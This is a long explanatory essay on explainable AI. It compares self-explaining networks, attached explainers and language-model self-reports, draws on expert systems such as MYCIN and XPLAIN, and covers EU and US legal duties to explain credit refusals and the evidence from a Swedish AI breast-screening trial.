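# Whether neural networks must explain their own predictions, and whether the explanation should come from the model or from an attached component

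## What it means to explain a prediction, and where an explanation can come from

A neural network is a computer program that calculates an output from an input using numbers set by training rather than by hand. A training procedure adjusts those numbers over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. Neural networks read X-rays, translate text, score loan applications and, in the form of large language models, write prose and code. They usually return an answer, such as a diagnosis, a probability or a sentence, without the reasons for it. People who must act on the answer or live with it often ask for those reasons, and the field of explainable AI tries to supply them. Two recurring questions in the field are whether a network needs to give reasons at all, and whether the reasons should come from the network itself or from a component attached to it.

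### What happens between the application and the refusal

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan. The applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, pays 1,410 of that towards existing debts, and moved to the present address eight months ago. The bank feeds these facts to the network as numbers, the input. The network's first layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every input number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

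*h* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The values *h* are *activations*, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Each later layer takes the previous layer's activations as input and does the same kind of computation, until a last step turns the final activations into a single figure, such as a 31 per cent chance of default. The bank lends only if this figure is below 20 per cent.

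The bank can print every weight and every activation, completely and correctly, but the effect of a weight depends on the rest of the input. Suppose one unit has a weight of 3 on the share of income that goes to debt, a weight of −2 on years at the address, and a constant of −0.5. For this applicant the sum is 3 × 0.47 − 2 × 0.67 − 0.5, which is below zero, so the unit passes on nothing, and its large weight on debt did not contribute to the refusal by this route. Had the applicant moved one month ago instead of eight, the same unit would have passed on about 0.74. The effect of that activation would then depend on the layers above, where no unit carries a label such as "overstretched" or "new to the area". The number of weights also makes the print-out hard to interpret. Even heavily compressed networks that do well on ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition, need at least 100,000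 adjustable numbers, according to a figure that Elton (2020) cites in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*.

### Faithful, plausible, justified

An *explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output, in a form a person can use. The print-out is not in a form a person can use. If the bank instead tells the applicant that repayments take up too much of their monthly income, the applicant can use that, but it may not be the true reason for the model's output.

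*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. The letter is faithful if the repayments drove the network's figure above 20 per cent, but unfaithful if the eight months at the address drove it and the network would have refused an applicant with half the debt. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A letter stating that the network had reacted to the hour at which the form came in might be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone would find it convincing. One way to check whether a letter is faithful is to run the network on a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the input, such as the same application with half the debt, and see whether the refusal stands.

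A *justification* gives grounds for believing that an output is correct, and these need not describe how the model reached it. For example, the bank might show that a third of its past borrowers with similar repayments defaulted. Those would be reasonable grounds for refusing the loan, however the decision was made. Conversely, a faithful explanation can reveal that a decision had no justification, which is often what the person asking wants to find out.

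Faithfulness is also complicated because an explanation can match a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. The rule "refuse when repayments exceed 45 per cent of income" might agree with the bank's network on nineteen applications in twenty. Elton distinguishes explanations like this, which reproduce many of a model's input-output pairs, from mechanistic explanations, which approximate the steps by which the model processes data. His example is a network that he and colleagues trained to find the first lumbar vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist finds it by working down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and taking the next one. The network's results were brittle, so Elton suspected that it relied on something cruder, such as a bright object just above the kidneys. An explanation based on ribs would have matched the network's output on most scans but misled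 anyone who wanted to know when it would fail.

Good accuracy also doesn't show how a network works inside. Elton cites work on detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where networks trained on the same data from different random starting values were equally accurate but produced noticeably different visual explanations. Part of that difference may come from the method used to produce the explanations rather than from the networks. A simple rule that fits the bank's decisions may fit several networks that work differently, and the rule can't be used to identify the unusual applicants on whom those networks would disagree.

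### Three sources, and some designs in between

The explanation can come from the computation itself. A *self-explaining network* computes its prediction from the explanation it shows. The bank's network might first produce readings such as "debt burden: high" and "residence: recent", and then calculate the risk from those readings alone. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort such designs into five families, according to whether the readable part consists of scores for pieces of the input, transparent functions, human-named concepts, comparisons with typical cases, or logical rules. They also warn that building an explanation into the network does not guarantee that it is meaningful, because without further constraints the intermediate values can encode accidental correlations.

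A model that handles language can also be asked to explain an output. Its answer is a *self-report*, a statement in words of why it gave that output. Self-reports are easy to obtain and read, but a self-report is itself another output, and asking for it does not ensure that it reflects the computation behind the first one. Elton points out that people accept each other's reasons on the assumption that those reasons correspond to what happened in the speaker's brain. We need evidence to make the same assumption about a language model.

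Or the bank can leave its network unchanged and add an *attached explainer*, a separate method or model that explains the network's predictions. Some attached explainers have access only to inputs and outputs. They submit altered applications and use the network's answers to work out which facts mattered. Others also read the activations, and the newest of these are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The result is usually a *post hoc explanation*, one made after the prediction for a model that was not designed to give one. Post hoc methods are attractive because they work on networks already in service, but Ji and colleagues write that they often take a lot of computing and have trouble capturing how the trained model processes its input.

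Many designs fall between these. Elton discusses two networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or not and also score them on visual attributes that doctors use, such as roundness and the sharpness of the margin. In each network, the diagnosis and the scores come from separate branches that share their early layers. The designers of both networks presented the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objects that they offered no evidence that the scores were related to the diagnosis. Shared early layers do not show that the diagnosis branch used roundness at all, and the scores do not show how much each attribute counted.

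His proposed remedy is to go to the layer where the branches part and measure how strongly each branch's output depends on the activations there. The measure is mutual information, which for two quantities *X* and *Y* is

MI(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ],

summed over all pairs of values. It is zero when knowing one quantity tells nothing about the other, and unlike ordinary correlation it picks up relationships that are not straight lines. That would catch an explanation branch with no connection to the diagnosis. It would not prove the explanation faithful, since two outputs can both track the size of a nodule without either being the reason for the other. Elton calls a system with these two outputs self-explaining; in the stricter sense used above it is not, because the diagnosis never passes through the attributes.

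### MYCIN and the replayed rule

The choice between these sources is older than deep learning. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford to diagnose infections and recommend drugs, is generally considered the first expert system with a real capacity to explain, according to *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004).

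MYCIN explained its reasoning by replaying it. When the program asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and it printed the rule it was trying to apply. It first listed what it had already established, that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then stated that if the infection also did not begin in hospital, there was strong evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY showed the goal that this conclusion served. HOW showed the rules behind an established fact, or the doctor's own earlier answer if the fact came from there. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the two features that made these replies possible. The rules used a library of only 60 building blocks, each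 with a template for turning it into English, and the program kept a "history tree" of every goal, every rule it tried, and the reason any rule failed.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful almost automatically, because they were records of its computation. Their limits became clear when Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained none of this information. MYCIN could show that it had followed the rule, but not why the rule was a good one. Some of its behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried rules in numerical order, so it often asked one question before another only because somebody had typed one rule in earlier. Lacave and Diez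 add that long chains of rules did not form a coherent argument for the reader.

### XPLAIN and the recorded reasons

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, described the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The program could translate its own code into English. Asked how it had dealt with a patient's underactive thyroid, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. This was accurate but mostly bookkeeping, and the doctor had to guess that the dose was about to go down. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, in informal trials that Swartout did not formally analyse, one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.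 He compared such programs to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution was to have a second program write the adviser and save a record of how it did so. This automatic programmer started from the goal "administer digitalis" and split it into narrower goals until it reached elementary operations. It drew on two stores of knowledge. One held causal facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its pacemaker. The other held principles of practice, such as that a doctor should give less of a drug when some finding in the patient makes it more dangerous. The tree of goals was saved, so when a doctor asked why XPLAIN requested the potassium level, it could explain the causal link, including the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and the resulting reduction in dose.

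So XPLAIN could justify as well as explain, and its justifications were tied to the program because the same reasoning had generated the code. Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake in the old adviser, which treated an underactive thyroid as something that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. An underactive thyroid in fact slows the drug's removal through the kidneys, which calls for a different correction. However, someone first had to put the medicine into machine-readable form, and Swartout rebuilt only parts of the adviser. The method also covers only programs written this way from the start. Swartout considered working backwards from an existing program to its reasons, but expected this to need just as much medical knowledge and to introduce ambiguity. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later took the more modest view that such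 records help people see why an author wrote a rule but do not prove the rule correct.

### Reconstruction

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, deliberately loosened the link between an expert system's explanation and its reasoning. They argued that a trace of problem-solving steps suits the engineer who maintains the system, but that the user often needs the reasoning substantially reorganised and supplemented with other knowledge. Their prototype, REX, filtered clues from the expert system's reasoning and passed them to a separate module, which used its own knowledge to build a supporting account. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the "line of reasoning" from the "line of explanation". He noted that human experts similarly use textbook knowledge to fill gaps in their memory of how they solved a problem.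 He suggested that if the system's real strategy was too complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute a more understandable one.

That gave users something they could follow and freed engineers from having to design every reasoning step for display, but explanations were no longer guaranteed to be faithful. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes the clearest example, a tool for planning cuts on a lathe. The tool ignored the trace entirely and could defend a plan made by the system, by an expert or by the user. Since its account would be the same whoever made the plan, it can't describe how the plan was made, and a user who thinks it does will misunderstand how the system works. The account is a justification, possibly an excellent one, and Kühn and Birk thought that this was mostly what end users wanted.

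### What carries over to networks

A neural network leaves a trace at least as complete as MYCIN's. Replay worked for MYCIN because its steps were already in terms doctors use, but the bank's print-out of activations is not in terms anyone uses. XPLAIN's remedy has no close counterpart for neural networks, because nobody reasoned out the weights. The nearest thing is what Elton calls a meta-level explanation, in terms of the training data, the architecture, the learning rule and the objective. That may explain the kind of network the bank has, but it hardly explains one refusal. Reconstruction is easy to apply to neural networks, but it has the same weakness there.

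The builders of expert systems mostly assumed that explanation was necessary. Swartout was sure that most physicians would reject a program that only collected data and delivered an answer. Lacave and Diez also thought explanation was necessary, but they found in 2004 that explanation methods were seldom used in real applications and that most systems of the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had. People disagree about whether a network needs to explain its predictions at all, and some would rather see it tested or its properties proved. Those who do want explanations disagree about which source gives the most faithful ones. Even a faithful explanation of the refused loan may not help the loan officer decide whether to let the refusal stand.

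## The case that large-scale use requires explanations

Those who think networks must explain their predictions usually start with the people accountable for decisions. People need to know the reasons for a decision to check, contest or correct it. Networks make so many decisions that no staff of analysts could explain them one at a time, so a machine must generate the reasons.

The bank from the previous section illustrates the first step. The loan officer who signs the refusal sees a figure of 31 per cent but cannot tell whether the network misread the income. If the officer learns that the figure resulted from existing debts, checking the file may reveal that somebody entered the same car loan twice. The applicant, who does not know what is in the file, can object to the double entry only if the bank mentions the debts. The bank's engineers need the reasons for many refusals to see that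 the network penalises everyone who has recently moved.

Only a faithful explanation serves these purposes. Suppose the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for the refusal, but the real reason was the eight months at the present address. The explanation is plausible, so the applicant pays off a loan and applies again, but gets the same answer because the debts were not the problem.

### Three hundred thousand hours

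If the bank refuses 300,000 applications a year and an analyst needs an hour to work out and write up the reasons for each refusal, the work takes 300,000 hours. A full-time analyst works about 1,760 hours a year (220 eight-hour days), so the bank would need about 170 analysts for the refusals alone.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each refusal took ten minutes to explain, 28 analysts would be enough, and a large bank could hire them. If only one refused applicant in fifty wanted reasons, three or four analysts could spend an hour on each request. That is realistic, because the European rights to an explanation depend on a request, and American lenders may tell refused applicants how to obtain the reasons instead of sending them to everyone. Volume alone is a strong argument for automation where every decision needs an explanation or the reasons must arrive within seconds,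 but a weaker one where few people ask.

A better argument for automation applies even to a single refusal. An analyst with an hour to spare has the application, the output and, on request, the print-out of weights. The analyst can infer from the application what a sensible lender would have disliked, but this reconstruction, like the lathe tool that could defend anybody's plan, reveals nothing about this network. To find out what affected the network's output, the analyst has to run it again with half the debt, or with two more years at the address, and compare the results, so a machine is already producing the evidence and the analyst is only writing it up.

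So for networks of this kind, the conclusion that a machine must generate the reasons is fairly secure, provided that people need reasons at all. That need is in doubt because some systems are already widely used without faithful explanations. The conclusion also doesn't settle which machine should generate the reasons. The bank could replace its 170 analysts with a self-explaining network, an attached explainer or a language model's self-reports. All three remove the labour cost, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one of them.

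### What people request and what they use

The oldest survey still cited on this point is Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems* (1981), which came from the group around MYCIN. Physicians rated possible requirements for a computer adviser, and they gave the highest rating to explaining its diagnostic and treatment decisions. Never making a wrong diagnosis came far lower. That ordering makes sense for doctors who expect to stay responsible for the patient, because they can tolerate an adviser's errors as long as they can see them. However, the physicians were mostly rating systems they had never used, and Lacave and Diez found two decades later that explanation methods seldom reached real applications.

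DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, made the same demand of deep learning. From 2017 to 2021 it ran an explainable AI programme for people such as intelligence analysts, who must decide whether to act on a machine's recommendation. The programme pursued three strategies. Teams working on "deep explanation" altered deep-learning methods so that networks learned more readable features or generated explanations alongside their outputs. Those working on "interpretable models" built structured or causal models that a person could read from the start. Those working on "model induction" treated a finished model as a black box and experimented on it to infer a simpler model that would explain its behaviour. DARPA therefore funded both models that explain themselves and attached explainers, without deciding in advance which was better.

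*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency's retrospective, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Users' preference for explanations is therefore weak evidence that explanations will help them.

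Companies that adopt AI show a similar gap between what they want and what they do. In McKinsey's 2024 survey on the state of AI, 40 per cent of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. It found that most explanation methods in use helped engineers debug models, and few served the people affected by the models' outputs. An engineer can look for faults using a few hundred explanations, so this use gives little support to the claim that all 300,000 applicants need one.

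In November 2026 Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The following week the group separately criticised new guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, for not addressing models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank that cannot explain a refusal can call its processes credible. The call for explanations is a political demand, and it does not show that borrowers would read them or that banks would use them.

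The evidence shows that people consistently say they want explanations, but that the people affected by decisions use them much less. Even so, a bank can't treat explanations as optional, because the law already requires it to give reasons in several settings.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in its preamble, not in its binding articles. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people do have such a right.

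An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it neither gave the customer meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not. The customer asked another court to enforce the ruling, and that court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

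The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. Providing the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the explanation has to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to a passage of the judgment quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

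These requirements closely match the distinctions in the previous section. The words "actually applied" mean the explanation must be faithful, which rules out a letter that a separate program writes without regard to how the score was produced. The demand for intelligibility rules out the print-out of weights and activations, even though the print-out is completely accurate. A plausible explanation is not enough, and neither is a justification such as the default rate among similar borrowers.

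The Court also suggested that it may be appropriate for an explanation to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank could write, for example, that with repayments of 1,000 euros a month instead of 1,410, the network's figure would have fallen below 20 per cent. Anyone with access to the network can check this counterfactual by submitting the altered application. Even if it is true, it is incomplete, because it does not show how the network combined the facts. Four more years at the same address might have lowered the figure just as much, and the bank chooses which change to mention.

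Companies often answer requests like this by citing trade secrets. The Court held that a company that considers the information protected must give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not make it a general rule to deny access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, so the refusal may fall outside it if a loan officer had real discretion. The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

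### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. Under *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, other than those under point 2. It must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, even if it bought the system from someone else.

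Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the bank's network does too. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR would therefore still mostly govern fully automated refusals, and Article 86 would add most where the loan officer decides after seeing the network's figure.

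Whether anyone can use the right today is harder to establish. Article 113 of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, kept that date but postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, because, according to its preamble, the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

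Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside Chapter III and the amendment did not postpone it. A legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states more generally that all the Act's remaining provisions began to apply that day unless the amendment had postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also shows the Act applying generally from August 2026.

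But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the postponed Section 1. In a presentation to national delegations, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission concluded that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Article 86 "may already apply", but it has no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to it.

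The Commission was describing its own proposal, which would have allowed it to bring the starting date forward. The final text has fixed dates but postpones the same sections, so the same reasoning applies. Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system" on the list in Annex III, and that classification comes from Article 6. An applicant's argument that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which is already part of the Act, therefore looks weak. The Commission's view does not bind the courts, but on the present text it is the better reading. Although Article 86 already applies, it will not help a refused borrower before 2 December 2027.

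Even then, many systems will be exempt. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was in service before that date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, further units of the same type and model share this exemption. If the bank installs its network in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, its applicants may never gain a right under Article 86. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

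### The American duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give applicants the specific, principal reasons for refusing them credit. Regulation B's official commentary, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2024), quoted in a circular on lending with AI, also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

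In one example from the circular, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. A letter that cites "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future earnings. A lender also may not tick the nearest reason on the standard form if the true one is missing. In another example, a lender cuts a credit line because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason, and the customer should learn the type of shop or goods. In a similar real case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they shopped at pawn shops and night clubs.

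Under the commentary, the lender must also disclose the true reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and the lender need not explain the connection. American law therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility and does not require a justification in the letter. If the bank's network reacted to the hour the form came in, a letter that gave this as the principal reason could satisfy the duty to give reasons, though using that factor might still be illegal on other grounds, such as discrimination.

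The CFPB said the duty helps prevent and detect discrimination, and lets applicants improve their credit standing and correct a lender's mistakes. The volume argument starts from much the same uses.

Lenders still have this duty, although the agency has withdrawn its guidance on it. In 2022 the CFPB announced that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular (PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*) and a later one on AI and standard forms (Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), based the withdrawal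 on a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute the documents' contents.

Neither circular imposed legal requirements of its own. They interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which both remain in force. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists changes to the provisions on indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

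### Points on a scorecard

Lenders automated this duty long before they had neural networks. On a traditional scorecard each fact about the applicant earns a number of points, and the score is their sum:

*S* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ

The commentary to Regulation B describes an acceptable way of picking the reasons. For each factor, the lender takes the average points of applicants who only just passed and subtracts the points of the applicant it refused. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the refused applicant scored 12 points for existing debts against an average of 30, 9 for time at the address against 15, and 25 for income against 27. The shortfalls are 18, 6 and 2, so the refusal letter lists debts first and time at the address second. A computer does this instantly, and the reasons are faithful because the score is the sum of the points.

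A second American statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, has a similar requirement for lenders that use credit scores. The lender must give the applicant the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four, in order of their effect. This list resembles what researchers call a *feature attribution*, a set of numbers measuring how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

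A neural network does not give each factor separate points that a lender could compare. In the unit from the previous section, the debts had an effect for an applicant who had moved last month but not for one who had moved eight months earlier. The refusal was therefore a joint effect of the debts and the recent move. Different methods divide such an effect differently and can rank the factors in a different order. The lender can still give accurate reasons, but it needs a method for finding them and evidence that the method works.

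### Whether the rules prefer a source

None of these rules specifies which component must produce the explanation. The commentary to Regulation B expressly leaves open the method of selecting reasons. The Court of Justice requires an account of what the company did, which may come from the scoring model or a separate program. Under these rules, any source is acceptable as long as the explanation is accurate and intelligible.

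This gives a self-explaining network a practical advantage, because the bank can point to the readings that produced the refusal and doesn't have to argue that a second program described the calculation correctly. The advantage disappears if the readings are too vague to use in a letter, or if a reading called "debt burden" has come to carry information about something else.

An attached explainer needs testing to justify the same confidence, and at high volume even a low error rate affects many people. If it finds the true principal reason in nineteen refusals out of twenty, 15,000 of the bank's 300,000 applicants will receive a wrong one every year. Neither the American nor the European rules set an acceptable error rate or prescribe a test for measuring it. Nothing forbids a bank from using a language model's self-report, but it needs the same testing because it can be fluent and still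 inaccurate.

Article 86 will also require an explanation of the system's role in the whole procedure, so the bank must be able to state what the loan officer did with the network's figure. No explainer can work that out from the network alone. If the officer approves nine in ten applicants whom the network rates as poor risks, the network's reasons account for only part of a refusal.

The rules may also restrict which networks a lender can use. The American statute has no exemption for complex networks, so a lender that can't get specific and accurate reasons for a particular network's decisions has to find a better explainer or stop using that network to refuse people credit.

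## The case that testing or proof can replace explanation

People who reject a general requirement for explanations usually still agree that a bank or a hospital needs good grounds for relying on a network's output. They doubt that an account of how the network produced the output is the best way to get those grounds, and they would settle for a justification. The justification can come from a test, which measures how often the network is right on cases where people know the answer, or from a proof that a particular answer is correct.

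### Lithium and the "lethal prejudice"

The argument for testing is most developed in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. It names the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first.

In 2019, London argued against Swartout's standard for expert systems, which was that a program should justify its advice from medical principles. He thinks this standard suits structural engineering, where people understand loads and materials well enough to predict that a bridge will stand. Doctors rarely know that much. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works remains uncertain. They are entitled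 to use such drugs because there is evidence that patients benefit.

London also argues that explanations have harmed patients by making untested treatments look sound. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. There were also plausible reasons to expect beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate to help people at high risk of lung cancer, but researchers stopped a trial of the supplements early because participants who took them developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate.

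London also doesn't accept that human judgement is more transparent. A doctor who decides whether a trial result applies to an older patient with several other illnesses relies on associations that colleagues can't inspect. If hospitals choose a readable model that misses more disease than an opaque one, patients are harmed, and London calls a blanket preference for readable models "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show benefits that outweigh the harm. He would restrict each network to the tasks for which tests have established its accuracy, compare it with current practice in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

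A neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths is a hard case for this view. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept their death rate down. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it. London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing practice, and that the error would be to use it for a different task without validating it for that task. London is right about this, but the reply relies on someone noticing that the tasks differ, which is easier with a model that people can read.

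Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods can help people study a model's general behaviour but can't justify a decision about one patient, so rigorous validation should come first. Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise the difficulty in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025): users often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. For example, if a program highlights part of a chest X-ray as the reason for a diagnosis of pneumonia, a doctor who sees a shadow there might assume that the network responded to the shadow, when it may have responded to something else in the same area.

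Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing. An entry in a patient's record, such as blood glucose, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it makes sense as a reason. A loan application is more like the record than the X-ray. If the bank's explainer picks out existing debts, the loan officer can understand that reason and look up the debts in the file, but still has to trust that they drove the figure.

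### What the Swedish radiologists saw

Researchers often say that doctors will not adopt networks that give no reasons. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, for example, found that only 18.8 per cent of the studies it covered included any form of explainability, and concluded that this limits clinical adoption. A randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden is a good test of the claim, because it measured what happened when radiologists worked with a network that gave them very little explanation.

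European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one that used Transpara, a commercial system built from neural networks. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas and gave each area its own score from 1 to 98. The radiologists were supposed to read the images first and switch on the marks only at the end. They were also told to recall the women in the highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

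For about seven examinations in ten, the radiologist saw only a number and, because of that number, there was no second reader. The marks on the other examinations helped more. In one case a mark highlighted a spiky mass that turned out to be a cancer 5 millimetres across. A mark like this shows a radiologist where to look, but not whether the network responded to the spikes, the density or something else. It might count as a very limited explanation, though it mainly helps the radiologist check the output by eye.

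*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers in each group.

| | With the network | Standard double reading |
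|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with the network detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5 per cent), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8 per cent) without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with noticeably more false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with the network, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the reduction may be due to chance. The result still met the trial's goal of ruling out a rate 20 per cent worse.

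Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led the study, said there was "a rather low bar to get started", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. This adoption contradicts the claim that doctors won't adopt a network without reasons for its outputs. It fits better with an argument reported in *To explain or not to explain* (2022), that health professionals care more about effective information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it.

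However, the trial tested a complete procedure in which a radiologist still read every examination, so it can't show how the network would perform alone or how much the marks contributed. It also had no group whose radiologists received fuller explanations, so it can't show whether receiving them would have improved the results.

The popularity of AI in everyday life is weaker evidence about serious decisions than the Swedish programme. More than a billion people use AI, usually without any faithful account of how it produced its answers. This shows that people will accept unexplained answers when errors are easy to spot or do little harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can taste the result, and a bad meal matters little. The refused borrower, however, did not choose the bank's network and can't easily tell whether it made a mistake.

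### An answer that carries its own proof

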